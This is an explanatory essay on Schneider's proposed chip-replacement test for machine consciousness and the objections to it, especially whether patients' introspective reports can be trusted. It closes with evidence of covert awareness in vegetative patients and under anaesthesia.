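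In the 2016 reply, Schneider imagines a customer in 2045 who goes to a company called I,Brain to upgrade an ageing brain. The customer stays awake while surgeons replace a part responsible for some aspect of experience. If the customer loses that aspect, such as part of the visual field, they will probably notice, and this would be a sign that the chip is made of the wrong material. If the chip works and they lose nothing, its material can support experience, at least inside a brain like theirs.

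### Reasons for wanting a test

Schneider regards it as an open question whether chips can support experience, partly for chemical reasons. Carbon forms stronger and more stable bonds than silicon and forms double bonds more easily, so it can make a very large number of compounds. Astrobiologists therefore think carbon is much better suited to life than silicon. In *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik (2018) suggest that if this difference matters for life, it might also matter for consciousness, even if silicon is better at processing information.

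The analogy is loose. The variety of carbon compounds matters so much to living things because they have to build and repair themselves out of molecules, and nobody has shown that experience depends on that variety. But the chemistry is still reason enough not to take silicon consciousness for granted, which is all Schneider and Mandik use it for.

Her other reason is that people do many complicated things without experiencing how they do them. A practised driver steers and changes gear with little awareness of the steps, and the visual system turns a flat pattern of light into solid objects without the person experiencing the calculation. Sophisticated processing therefore does not guarantee experience, and Schneider fears that chips might do all of a person's thinking without it, as the brain already does some. This is a good reason to doubt that clever behaviour proves consciousness, but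 it gives no reason to suspect silicon in particular, because the driver's unconscious processing takes place in neurons.

In an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider describes a shop in 2040 that sells "Merge", a series of enhancements that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If microchips cannot support experience, the customer is paying to end their life as a conscious being, and friends and family might never find out. Schneider and Mandik say that a cautious person would wait for confirmation that consciousness survives the change, in contrast to "metaphysical daring", Mandik's term for betting that it does. The chip test would let a cautious customer risk one small brain region first.

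The same result would bear on AI systems made from similar chips. Schneider and Mandik can think of one other source of evidence about silicon, the discovery of extraterrestrial silicon-based life that had developed its own words for what experiences are like. Nobody could say that such creatures had copied those words from humans or that a programmer had put them there. Schneider and Mandik consider this discovery unlikely.

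### One region at a time

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe the version of the test in Schneider's *Artificial You*. Surgeons temporarily suppress activity in a small region of the brain. A chip receives the region's incoming signals, computes on them, and sends signals to the areas that normally receive the region's output. The patient then introspects and reports whether their experience seems unchanged. If it does, the surgeons move on to the next region. If the patient reports a loss, they stop. The chips pass the full test if they replace the whole brain without the patient ever noticing a loss.

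When a being made entirely of chips says that it is conscious, Schneider does not take its word for it, since a good imitation of a person would say the same. But she trusts a person who has had one small part of the brain replaced, because she assumes that neither intelligence nor consciousness would vanish all at once. Each chip therefore has to replace less tissue than any theory under consideration treats as the crucial basis of consciousness.

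Suppose the surgeons choose a patch of visual cortex that handles an area to the right of wherever the patient is looking. The patient stares at a cross in the middle of a photograph of a house, with a red door to the right of the cross, and describes what they see. The surgeons then quieten the patch and switch on the chip. They continue if the patient says the door looks as red and sharp as before, and stop if the patient reports a grey smudge or nothing where the door was.

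Because the suppression is temporary, the surgeons could switch off the chip and let the tissue work again. If the door came back, they would know they had not simply injured the patient. They could also alternate between chip and tissue several times without telling the patient which was active, to check that the patient's reports depended on which was active and not on the patient's expectations. Moravec's button had the same purpose, but Schneider's chip, unlike his simulation, may be inaccurate, so the patient may notice a difference.

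The surgeons could also test what the patient can still do by flashing small lights where the door was and asking the patient to guess when each one appears. If the patient guesses no better than chance, the chip is probably not passing on visual information, most likely because of an engineering fault. If the patient guesses correctly but says they see nothing, as in blindsight, the result is closer to what Schneider fears, because the chip is carrying information without the experience that used to go with it. But people whose brains contain only neurons can also have blindsight after an injury, so this result would not show that the chip is made of the wrong material. The chip might instead be sending its signals to too few places, or in the wrong form.

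The test can also use evidence beyond the patient's introspection. Schneider and Mandik expect a loss to show in what the patient says or in odd behaviour, and they mention blindness denial, in which a blind patient insists that they can see. Such a patient would tell the surgeons that the chip was working, and the surgeons would have to detect the problem from behaviour, such as walking into furniture. In *Artificial You*, a talk with the same title as her book, Schneider also has neuroscientists check carefully for changes. These checks can detect a loss when the patient's behaviour doesn't fit their claims, but not when the patient still behaves normally.

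### What the results would show

If the chips pass, Schneider concludes that their material can support experience in principle. A particular machine made of the same material might still not be conscious, because the patient's chips work inside a human brain, with its attention, working memory and brainstem, and a machine may have nothing similar. For example, it may lack a global workspace, which makes information available throughout a mind. Schneider also imagines a superintelligent machine that has mastered everything and has got rid of experience because experience is too slow. She points out that it is already hard to tell what sort of organization consciousness requires in an octopus.

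The conclusion also applies only to the kind of chip tested. Schneider requires the test to use chips of the same material and design as the AI's, and future chips may use graphene or carbon nanotubes instead of silicon. A success with graphene would leave the question about silicon open, and a success with one silicon design might not extend to another.

Passing the test also would not show that the patient survives. Schneider told Horgan that replacing too much of a brain might kill the person, even if chips can support consciousness. She calls this "brain drain". The resulting being could be conscious and remember the patient's childhood without being the patient.

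A single failure is much weaker evidence than a pass. A good chip may be loosely connected to the surrounding tissue, or the designers may have left out an important feature of the neurons. Schneider and Mandik call such a failure a "substitution failure" and accept that engineers might eventually fix it. It would become reasonable to suspect the chip's material only if engineers kept trying for years and never succeeded.

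Schneider has described the strength of this evidence in different ways. With Mandik, she wrote that a long record of failure would provide "some evidence" but could never be definitive, since scientists might have missed something. In her talk, the customer keeps going back for ten years, until the designers give up on every kind of microchip. Schneider considers this "strong evidence" that machines based on those materials are not conscious. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because ten years is a short time to learn how to copy part of a brain, and how much the failures count as evidence depends on how well the designers understood what they were copying.

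Perhaps because of these limits, Schneider's chapter *How to Catch an AI Zombie* treats the chip test as one of several, alongside a test in which an AI answers increasingly demanding questions and another based on integrated information theory.

These conclusions are all about the chip. Suppose the patient correctly reports that the red door has disappeared. They remember the door, are alarmed that it has gone, and can still hear the surgeons and feel the headrest. They have lost part of their visual experience, as people often do after a stroke, and are plainly not a zombie of any kind. A report of loss is therefore evidence that the chip has failed, but also that the patient is still conscious, because someone has to be conscious to notice that an experience is missing.

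Schneider warns that chips could turn people into zombies, by which she means customers who, at the end of the process, would behave like conscious people but have no experience. They would not be philosophical zombies in the strict sense, because a philosophical zombie is physically identical to a conscious person and these customers would have chips in their brains. They would also report no loss of experience, so any the test produced would be among the people who passed it.

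### Chips that are not exact copies

In the 2016 reply, Schneider says it is probably a mistake to assume that brain chips will be functional isomorphs of the tissue they replace. Some may be faster and more efficient, and may even enhance consciousness. Others may be crude copies of a minicolumn, a narrow column of roughly a hundred neurons in the cortex. Which kind people receive will depend on how medicine develops.

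The philosopher Henry Shevlin and others asked Schneider whether she was denying that the laws of nature allow an accurate silicon copy of a brain. She replied that she was not (Schneider 2017). She thinks that if the chips had all the dispositions of neurons, the resulting brain would be conscious, and she finds it plausible that the patient's experience would never fade along the way. On this point she agrees with Chalmers. She doubts only that anyone will make such chips. The laws of nature also allow a gold sphere the size of Venus, but nobody has a good enough reason to pay for one. Companies want AI systems that clean houses or give advice, and a system may do this well without the properties that make neurons conscious. Companies may even prefer systems that lack these properties, since creating conscious beings and putting them to work raises ethical problems.

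The test is worth doing because real chips are inaccurate. A patient with a perfect isomorph would report no change whether or not their experience had changed. But an inaccurate chip differs from the original tissue in material and also, slightly, in function. If the patient reports a loss, the surgeons can't tell from the report which difference caused it.

Schneider and Mandik argue that if silicon cannot support experience, a silicon part can never be a true isomorph, because it would surely signal to other brain areas that something was wrong, as happens after brain damage. This assumes that the absence of experience would by itself alter the signals leaving the region. After a stroke, the signals change because the neurons that sent them have died. A chip sends the signals its designers built it to send, and they will be trying to match the originals as closely as they can. Whether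 it would also send a sign of missing experience depends on whether experience affects a region's output in some way that the designers have failed to copy.

### Chips built to deceive

Schwitzgebel responded to the TEDx talk with his own story about I,Brain. In the story, the evidence is a person's memory of having been conscious while running on silicon, and that memory may be false. Schneider agrees that nobody should trust such a test, but says it differs from hers, in which a person whose brain is still mostly biological checks their experience as the change happens.

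She does accept that someone might build a chip that deceives the patient during the operation. This "sham qualia chip" would support no experience but would make the rest of the brain respond as if the experience continued. In the example of the house, the patient would no longer experience the door but would go on sincerely describing it.

Schneider sets such chips aside for practical reasons. Systematically fooling someone about what they see would take a great deal of work, so researchers would try to make a genuine replacement first. They would also know if they had built a sham and could tell others. They might still offer it out of kindness to patients who would otherwise miss their sight. But if they turned to shams because every attempt at a genuine replacement had failed, that would suggest that chips were the wrong material or that the designers needed to start again. The main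 exception she allows is a "zombie dictatorship" that secretly wants to eliminate conscious life, and she jokingly proposes a global ban.

In a note beneath Schneider's reply, Schwitzgebel says he is not sure that a sham chip would be harder to make than a genuine one. His doubt seems justified, because both chips have to send the right signals to the rest of the brain, but only the genuine one also has to support experience. If silicon cannot support experience, engineers who tried to copy a brain region's signals might make a sham by accident. Udell and Schwitzgebel therefore leave deliberate deception out of their criticism and argue that ordinary, well-made chips could mislead the patient just as badly.

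### Feeding conscious tissue and replacing it

The chips that already help people see and hear don't show that chips can support experience, because a chip can help by sending signals to the living tissue that supports the experience, much as an eye does. To pass Schneider's test, a chip has to take the place of that tissue. Schneider and Mandik draw a related contrast when they discuss whether a mind can extend beyond the brain. Information from a notebook or laptop has to enter through the senses, whereas an implant could in principle work like a region of the brain.

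Retinal implants, which can give some sight to people whose light-sensitive cells have died, work like an eye in this respect. The implant stimulates the surviving retinal cells with small electric currents, and these cells send signals along the optic nerve to the brain.

The implant does the job of the dead retinal cells, so in one sense it has replaced part of the nervous system. But it sends signals to a living visual cortex, and on the usual view visual experience arises in the brain, not the retina. Whether the patient sees again is therefore not evidence about whether a chip can support experience. The same is true of implants that bypass the eye and optic nerve and stimulate the visual cortex directly, because they also work by making living neurons fire.

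An artificial hippocampus would come closer to replacement. The hippocampus is a part of the brain that people need to form new memories, and Schneider told Horgan that Ted Berger's laboratory had created a device to do its work in patients who have lost this ability. But people with severe damage to the hippocampus still see colours and feel pain. If such a device restored their memory, it would show that a chip can do important work inside the brain, but not that it can do the work experience depends on.

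The distinction also complicates the chip test, because researchers disagree about which parts of the brain support visual experience and which only supply them with information. If the replaced tissue only sends information about the red door to another region, the patient will go on seeing the door as long as the chip sends the right signals, even if no chip could ever support an experience. To treat a successful replacement as evidence that the chip supports experience, the surgeons would need to know that the tissue they replaced was itself part of the basis of the experience, which no one yet knows with confidence.

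Replacing the whole brain would solve this problem. With no living tissue left for the chips to feed, they would have to be supporting any experience there was. But the only reports of it would come from the being whose word Schneider was unwilling to take. Early in the operation, the person reporting still has an almost entirely biological brain, but the chips may only be feeding it.

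## Can the subject's own report be trusted?

The chip test relies on what people say about their experience while surgeons replace parts of their brains with chips. Udell and Schwitzgebel (*Journal of Consciousness Studies*, 2021) argue that people who want such a test have little reason to believe these reports. People want the test because they suspect that someone with a brain made entirely of chips could claim to be conscious and be wrong, but the test relies on the same kind of claim from someone with a brain made partly of chips.

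### The audience problem

If we knew the correct theory of consciousness, we could check whether a machine fitted it. Since we don't, Udell and Schwitzgebel think the next best thing would be a neutral test, whose results people with conflicting theories could all accept. No test could satisfy everyone, because some theorists think all matter is conscious and others think consciousness requires an immaterial soul. But some tests are more neutral than others, and the chip test looks promising because the patient only has to introspect, whichever theory is true.

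Udell and Schwitzgebel call the person before the operation r0, the person after the last of n replacements rn, and the person at any stage in between ri. If surgeons replace 100 regions, r1 has one chip, r50 has fifty, and r100 has no living brain tissue left. Replacing the whole brain in a single operation would also produce r100.

The test is meant for people who doubt r100 when it says it is as conscious as ever. Schneider hopes to settle that doubt with similar statements from r1, r2 and the other partly replaced patients. This works only if those patients are better witnesses to their own experience than r100 is, and Udell and Schwitzgebel do not think she has shown that they are. They call this the audience problem, because people who doubt r100 should doubt the patients too, and people who would believe r100 don't need the test.

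They find the same problem in Schneider's AI Consciousness Test, which she developed with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner. Researchers prevent an AI from learning how people talk about consciousness, then see whether it can discuss ideas such as souls and body swapping. In *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, an article for Nautilus, Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that passing the test could persuade only people with just the right amount of scepticism, who would disbelieve an AI that merely says it is conscious but believe one that also talks fluently about ghosts.

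### Optimists and doubters

Optimists think that a silicon brain would be conscious if it did the same work as a living one, so they already believe r100. They may wonder whether the surgeons have connected the chips properly, but they don't need r50 to tell them that silicon can support experience.

The problem for doubters depends on what they think introspection is. Some philosophers hold that introspection cannot go wrong, because an introspective judgment contains the experience it is about. The judgment is "I'm experiencing this", with the experience itself in place of "this". On this view, a person who lacks the experience cannot make the judgment, so they cannot make it falsely. Udell and Schwitzgebel list Chalmers among the defenders of such views.

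A doubter who accepts that every genuine introspective judgment is true, but thinks r100 has no experience, must say that r100 does not introspect and that some other process produces the words "I'm still in pain". But r99 has nearly the same brain, so the same process may well produce its words too, and it is hard to say where in the operation genuine introspection would have stopped. The doubter can therefore be sure that genuine introspective judgments are true and still not know whether the patient has made one.

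The patient is in no better position to tell. Suppose a chip has removed someone's pain but sends the rest of the brain its usual signals. The patient will think "I'm in pain" as confidently as before. On the view that introspection is infallible, this thought isn't a genuine judgment, because it lacks the experience that a genuine judgment would contain. But to discover this, the patient would have to examine the thought, and the result would depend on the same signals. So this view of introspection doesn't make the test reliable.

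Other doubters think introspection is more like eyesight, a process that collects information about a person's experience and can get it wrong. They can say either that r100 does not introspect, which raises the same difficulty about r99, or that it introspects and wrongly concludes that it is conscious. If r100 can make that mistake, r60 might wrongly conclude that nothing has faded. Replacing the brain slowly does not protect against this mistake, and Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest that people sometimes fall into an error more easily when it happens gradually.

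### Asking about thirst

Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate the objection with a deliberately simple model of introspection. In the model, one part of the brain, the introspection module, sends query signals to other regions, A, B and C, and uses the signals that come back to judge which experiences the person is having. Region B normally supports the experience of thirst.

The surgeons suppress region B with a magnetic field and switch on a chip in its place. An examiner asks the patient, who has drunk nothing since the night before, whether they still feel thirsty. The introspection module sends its query to region B as usual, and the chip sends the reply. Because the engineers designed the chip to send the signals that the neurons would have sent, the module receives much the same reply as before, and the patient says, after careful thought, "Yes, I'm still thirsty." The patient is right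 if the chip supports the experience of thirst and wrong if it does not, but the module receives the same signal in both cases.

Nobody in this example is trying to deceive the patient. The engineers may not know which signals the patient uses for introspection, because they only have to copy all of region B's signals as well as they can. If they left out the reply to the introspection module, the patient might report that the thirst had gone, and the engineers would sensibly treat this as a fault and correct it. These corrections would make the patient's reports sound normal whether or not the chip supported any experience.

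The more likely patients would be to report no change even if their experience had gone, the less a doubter should learn from that report. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doubter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that chips can support experience. If they can, 95 per cent of patients will report no change, and the rest will report problems because of faulty surgery. If only 10 per cent would report no change when chips cannot support experience, such a report should raise the doubter's confidence that they can from 50 to about 90 per cent. But if the chips copy the signals so well that 90 per cent would report no change even without experience, the report should raise the doubter's confidence only to about 51 per cent.

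A neuroscientist could also explain an ordinary person's claim to be thirsty in terms of signals, without mentioning experience. This would not normally make anyone doubt the thirst, because the thirst presumably depends on the same processes that produce the claim. Udell and Schwitzgebel make this point about the AI Consciousness Test, but it also applies to the patient with the chip. The doubter worries that the chip could produce the signals without the thirst. Since the signals are enough to explain the patient's report, the report gives the doubter little reason to stop worrying.

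Udell and Schwitzgebel acknowledge that introspection probably does not work through a single module. They need to assume only that people judge their experience partly from signals sent by the brain regions that support it, and that chips can copy those signals. A more complicated network would give the chips more signals to copy, but it would not by itself make the patient better at detecting a missing experience. If the surgeons also replaced the introspective machinery, anyone who thinks introspection must be conscious would have a further reason to doubt that the patient was introspecting at all.

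### Remembering what a machine did

Memory can mislead people in a similar way. In *How to Accidentally Become a Zombie Robot* (Schwitzgebel, 2016), a customer in 2045 visits iBrain, a company that replaces ageing brains with silicon. The customer worries that uploaded people have killed themselves and left unconscious copies behind, so the company offers a trial. It sedates the customer, scans their brain without damaging it, and runs a copy in a robot. The robot announces that it is conscious, jogs and does jumping jacks. The company then pauses the copy and adds its memories to the customer's brain.

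The customer wakes up, remembers being conscious in the robot, and asks for a permanent upload. But the company created this memory by changing living neurons, and the customer recalls it with a living brain. The memory would seem just as vivid even if the robot had felt nothing. More trials would make the customer more confident, but they would all have the same flaw.

Schwitzgebel then changes the story to answer the objection that a robot capable of acting just like the customer would have to be conscious. In the new version, the company saves money by never running the robot. It uses the scan to predict what the customer would have done and installs memories of having done it. The customer is just as sure of having been conscious in the robot, although the robot never operated. Schwitzgebel adds that a customer could be misled without any fraud, because a machine might do too little during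 a trial to be fully conscious but still leave memories vivid enough to make the customer think that it had been.

Schneider's patients check their experience during the operation, so they do not depend on memories of this kind. They do have to remember how thirsty they felt before the chip went in, but they had that experience with a living brain, so the doubter has no special reason to question it. In comments beneath Schneider's 2016 reply, Schwitzgebel granted that her version might avoid the memory problem, though he suspected that the underlying difficulty was the same. The thirst example supports his suspicion, because the patient relies on signals that would be the same if the chip supported no thirst, just as the iBrain customer relies on memories that would be the same if the robot had felt nothing.

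One reader suggested giving the robot a green button to press whenever it established that it was conscious at that moment, which would remove the need for memory. Schwitzgebel replied that he could write a short program that answered "yes" when asked if it had experience. The reader objected that the robot would have to work through the question rather than give a stock answer. That would make the answer more impressive, but a doubter still could not tell from it whether experience had played any part.

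### The objection applied to Chalmers

*An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) uses similar reasoning against the argument about Joe, whose experience has faded without his noticing. Chalmers wants to persuade people who are undecided about whether Robot, the complete silicon copy, is conscious. If they took Robot's word for it, they would not need an argument. Yet Chalmers expects them to agree that Joe could not be badly wrong about his own experience.

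Schwitzgebel considers two patients who are close together in the series between the original person and Robot. The later one, patient J, has so many chips that if Robot has no experience, J probably has none either. The earlier one, patient I, may still have some faded experience. Anyone who doubts Robot's claims should also doubt J's, and because patient I is so similar to J, they have no clear reason to be confident about patient I. They could start with the original person and extend their trust forward along the series, or start with Robot and extend their distrust back, and Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to prefer either.

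Chalmers can answer part of this, because his argument does not treat the patients' reports as evidence in the way Schneider's test does. He relies on the generalization that conscious, rational and attentive people are not hugely wrong about their experience. If Robot and J have no experience, their false claims are no exception to this, because they are not conscious people. But if I is conscious and has badly faded experience, then I is an exception. Someone could therefore distrust Robot and still find it implausible that I is so badly mistaken.

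Schwitzgebel explains how such a mistake would happen. Chalmers stipulates that the chips send exactly the same signals as the neurons, so I's introspective processes receive what they would have received if the experience had not faded. Schwitzgebel compares this to judging the color of a tree. A person with good eyesight can normally tell whether a tree fifty feet away in good light is green. If someone puts a red tree there, along with a device that turns all the red light into green light before it reaches the person's eyes, the person will say that the tree is green. This mistake is not surprising, and it does not show that their eyesight is bad in ordinary conditions.

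The explanation works even if ordinary people judge their experience very well. Schwitzgebel has long argued that they do not, but he deliberately leaves that view out of this objection. He says Block's similar criticism in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* prompted his own. Block also observed that no familiar case involves introspection as unreliable as Joe's would have to be, but the familiar cases all involve people with neurons.

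The tree example also applies to Chalmers's second argument, about the apple whose colour switches between red and blue, because the neural circuit and its silicon backup send the same signals to the rest of the brain. Schwitzgebel also considers the possibility that a person experiences red whenever the introspection module itself represents red. To change the experience, the surgeons would then have to install a silicon backup of the module. The two modules might produce different experiences, but they would apply the same concepts and store the same memories, so the person could not notice the change. People may already miss small changes of this kind, for example when a shade of maroon looks slightly different after a blink. A change from red to blue would be much larger, but the person would miss it for much the same reason.

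Schwitzgebel admits that it would be more elegant if Robot and everyone else in the series were conscious and right about their experience. That elegance gives undecided people some reason to accept Chalmers's conclusion, which Schwitzgebel finds plausible on other grounds. But people who suspect that experience depends on biology already doubt that nature is so tidy, so they can accept that Joe would be wrong and explain why. Mogensen, who relies on vagueness, does not have to explain the mistake.

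### Do early reports deserve more trust?

The comparison with r100 casts much more doubt on reports from late in the operation than on early ones, because r99 has almost the same brain as r100. r1's brain is still almost the same as r0's. Schneider could reasonably distrust r100 because it may have no experience at all, but treat r1 differently because it still has ninety-nine living regions and is almost certainly conscious.

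Udell and Schwitzgebel accept that their worry would be less serious if any loss of experience were certain to begin early. They see no reason to assume this, since experience might start to fade only after half the brain had been replaced. They add that even if the loss did begin early, patients might not be able to detect it by introspection.

Surgeons could avoid relying on late reports by restoring each region before testing the next. In a brain with 100 regions, each chip would then be tested while the other 99 regions were still living tissue. Each report would come from someone who was almost certainly conscious and could still introspect. This would remove the worry that the patient had become too much like r100 to introspect, but it would not show that all the chips together could support experience.

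The problem in the thirst example can arise with the very first chip, while the patient's introspection module is still alive and working. The patient is conscious of the examiner's voice and the bright lights, and may report both correctly but still be wrong about thirst, because region B would send the same signal without the experience. The report's reliability depends on the connection between that signal and the experience. If the chip has broken that connection, living tissue elsewhere in the brain cannot restore it.

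This is a serious problem for Schneider because she relies on small replacements to keep the patient's reports trustworthy. Small replacements do make it more likely that the patient is still conscious. But a small chip may be easier to copy accurately than a large one, and the patient would then be less likely to notice if a particular experience disappeared.

### Does it help if the engineers are honest?

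In 2016, before Udell and Schwitzgebel published their objection, Schneider set sham chips aside partly because honest researchers would know if they had built one. Honesty rules out some misleading chips. A dishonest company could sell one that always signals thirst when the introspection module queries it. Honest engineers would make the signal depend on the state of the patient's body, so after a few glasses of water the patient would say the thirst had gone. They could also compare the chip's signals with recordings of the original neurons in many situations.

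These checks can show that the chip does the same work as region B, but the doubter already suspects that a chip could do this work without supporting any experience. The engineers have no instrument that measures whether thirst accompanies the signal they can measure.

Schneider would have a better answer if the absence of experience always changed the signals, as she and Mandik suppose. The patient's introspection module might then receive an abnormal reply, and the patient might correctly report that something was missing. But the test was meant to settle whether chips could copy the brain's work without supporting experience, and someone who believes that missing experience always changes the signals has already ruled that out. They could also look for the abnormal signals with electrodes instead of asking the patient about thirst.

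### What the test could still check

Udell and Schwitzgebel still think the chip test might suit researchers who believe that consciousness depends on how a brain is organized at a level between the details of single cells and outward behaviour. Replacing a whole brain at once might produce a machine that talked like the original person but worked very differently inside. For example, it might mostly pass signals forwards, whereas the brain had sent many back and forth between regions. This difference could be hard to detect from conversation.

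If surgeons replaced one brain region at a time, each chip would have to work with the living tissue around it. If a region normally sends signals back to another and its chip does not, the other region would stop receiving signals it needed, and the patient might report that their experience had changed. Surgeons could then redesign the chip before continuing. A series of successful replacements would provide some evidence that the final brain was organized like the original, which would matter to anyone who thought such organization was enough for consciousness.

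Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest that supporters of integrated information theory might use the test in this way. The test could reveal missing connections between a chip and the rest of the brain, but not every difference that matters under the theory. A chip could calculate the right signals without the physical feedback that the theory requires. The surrounding tissue would still receive everything it needed, and the patient would report no change.

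Udell and Schwitzgebel expect the test to be more informative than a successful whole-brain replacement only for people with particular worries about organization. They still regard it as progress, especially if researchers combine it with other tests and a theory of why the organization matters. In this more modest use, a report of no change is evidence that a chip exchanges the right signals with the rest of the brain, and a report of loss is evidence that it does not. Engineers can investigate such a failure without first deciding whether silicon can support experience.

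## What a failure to report shows

Suppose an examiner asks a patient with a brain chip about the smell of a cup of coffee, and the patient stays silent or answers "nothing". The examiner learns less from this than from a report of loss, because a missing report has at least five possible explanations:

1. The patient has no experience of the smell, like someone who has lost the sense of smell after a virus.
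2. The patient experiences the smell but is attending to something else, as people may do with background noise.
3. The patient experienced the smell and has already forgotten it, as people forget most of their dreams.
4. The patient knows what they are smelling but cannot put it into words, which can happen after a stroke that damages language.
5. The patient has the words but cannot speak or move, like someone who wakes up paralysed during surgery.

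The experience is missing in only one of these cases. The fourth is the easiest to accept. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, may be unable to name coffee or understand a question about it, but they drink it and make a face if the milk is sour, so nobody concludes that they taste nothing.

The second is more controversial. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris (1999), people counted the passes between basketball players in a video, and about half failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. They may not have experienced the gorilla, or they may have experienced it without forming any judgment about it. Makaela Nartker and colleagues (2025) tested more than 25,000 people in similar experiments. Those who said they had noticed nothing unusual still did better than chance when guessing where the unexpected object had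 been or what it looked like. Some had probably noticed a little and not thought it worth mentioning. Others may have taken in the information without experiencing it, as blindsight patients seem to do, so the experiments do not settle whether people experience what they ignore.

### Patients who do not respond

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues examined a 23-year-old woman whom doctors had diagnosed as vegetative, five months after a road accident. People in a vegetative state open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking, but show no sign of awareness. The researchers put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. They asked her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds, to rest, and later to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. Imagining tennis produced activity in an area involved in planning movements, and imagining the house produced activity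 in areas involved in navigation. Healthy volunteers showed the same patterns.

Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" had triggered these patterns automatically. In *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007), Owen's team presented further data against this and argued that conscious awareness was still the simplest explanation. An automatic response to a word should also fade quickly, but the woman's brain activity continued until the researchers told her to rest. Someone who separates experience from access as sharply as Block does could reply that she understood the instructions without experiencing anything. But the same could be said of a patient who squeezes a doctor's hand when asked, and doctors rightly treat that as a sign of consciousness.

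There are other patients like her. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 353 adults with severe brain injuries at six centres, who were tested with functional MRI, EEG (which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp) or both. Of the 241 patients who did not follow any command at the bedside, 60, or 25 per cent, followed one during these tests. About half of those 60 already showed other signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes, but the rest had seemed entirely unconscious. The proportion ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across centres, and the patients were not a random sample, so the true rate among all such patients could be quite different. The study still leaves little doubt that some people who cannot respond understand what others say to them.

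Doctors can also overlook responses that a patient does make. *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* compared clinical consensus with a standard behavioural scale in 44 patients whose medical teams had agreed that they were in a vegetative state. When researchers assessed each patient with the scale, they found signs of awareness in 18, mostly small ones such as purposeful eye movements.

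### Healthy people who fail the same tests

We can learn little from a brain-injured patient who fails such a test, because nobody knows independently whether the patient is conscious. Healthy volunteers are more informative because they are awake, want to cooperate, and can say afterwards what they were doing. Before testing patients, the centres in the study by Bodien and colleagues tried their methods on groups of 5 to 16 healthy people. Everyone passed in some groups, but up to 30 per cent failed in others.

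Patients who could follow commands at the bedside did much worse, with only 43 of 112 passing. The other 69 failed a test of whether they could follow commands, although an examiner had seen them do it. The tests require patients to concentrate for several minutes and remember what they are supposed to be imagining, which is harder than squeezing a hand once. The researchers also set a high threshold for a pass, to avoid telling a family that a patient was aware on the basis of a random fluctuation. This makes a pass more convincing, but it also means that more conscious people fail.

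The result can also depend on the equipment. *Multiple tasks and neuroimaging modalities increase the likelihood of detecting covert awareness* describes one patient who could respond at the bedside. This patient showed no significant activity in the scanner when asked to imagine things, but produced a reliable signal on EEG.

A dispute over an earlier EEG study shows how much passing or failing can depend on statistics. In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues asked 16 patients in a vegetative state and 12 healthy volunteers to imagine moving their right hand or their toes. They trained a computer program to tell the two kinds of recording apart, then tested it on new recordings. They concluded that three of the patients had followed the instructions, though three of the healthy volunteers failed the test.

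In *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"*, Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues obtained the data and found no reliable evidence that any of the patients had done the task. Patients heard the instructions in blocks, with a series of "hand" trials followed by a series of "toe" trials, and the original analysis always compared neighbouring blocks. But the patients' recordings contained a lot of muscle interference, which changed slowly over the session. If a patient's face happened to be tenser during one block than during the next, the program could tell the blocks apart even if the patient imagined nothing. When Goldfine and colleagues compared blocks that were further apart, the program's accuracy fell to chance for one of the three patients and below chance for another.

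The original analysis had also treated every trial as independent. For one patient, the program sorted about 124 of 202 trials correctly, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance if the trials were independent. But if muscle tension makes all the trials in a block alike, the 202 trials amount to only a few independent ones, and 124 correct answers are not surprising. After Goldfine and colleagues allowed for this, one patient still had a result that would occur by chance about once in 35 times. Among 16 patients, one such result could easily occur by chance, and it was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of patients. The healthy volunteers who had passed the first time still passed.

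The reanalysis removed the evidence that the three patients were aware, but it did not show that they were unaware. Goldfine and colleagues told a reviewer that "it is unclear whether one could ever demonstrate that signals are absent", and avoided calling the patients' results negative. Researchers have since looked for easier tasks. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) studied a man whom doctors had repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over 12 years. They asked him to try to move his hands instead of imagining it, and reported signs on EEG that he was trying.

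The healthy volunteers are the strongest evidence that a conscious person can fail a test for consciousness, because they were undoubtedly conscious. But they failed by not producing a particular electrical signal, and they would have said yes if someone had asked whether they were awake. Evidence that conscious people can also fail to answer questions about their experience has to come from people who cannot speak or who no longer remember it.

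### Responding under anaesthesia

Surgical patients often receive an anaesthetic to make them unconscious and a muscle relaxant to keep them still. If the anaesthetic does not work, the relaxant prevents them from telling anyone. In the isolated forearm technique, which dates from the 1970s, a doctor inflates a cuff around one forearm before injecting the relaxant, so the drug does not reach that hand. A researcher can then ask the patient to squeeze with it.

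Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022), in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, used this technique with 338 patients aged 18 to 40, shortly after doctors had put a breathing tube in their windpipes. Thirty-seven patients (11 per cent) responded to a command. To check whether these responses were just reflexes, the researchers also said a nonsense statement to the patients. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the opposite. This difference suggests that some patients understood the command, but the numbers are small and the result is only just statistically significant.

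Scimex's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be ‘conscious’ following intubation*, a summary of the study for journalists, reports that nobody remembered the commands afterwards, although one patient clearly remembered the surgery. Relying on interviews after the operation would have missed nearly all of the responses. Paralysis prevented these patients from speaking when they responded, and they had forgotten by the time they could speak.

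Other studies have found higher rates. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a review of how the anaesthetic ketamine affects the brain, cites an analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients, or about 35 per cent, responded at some point. Many of those studies had weak methods, and they used different drugs and doses, so the figure is a poor guide to how often patients respond during an ordinary operation.

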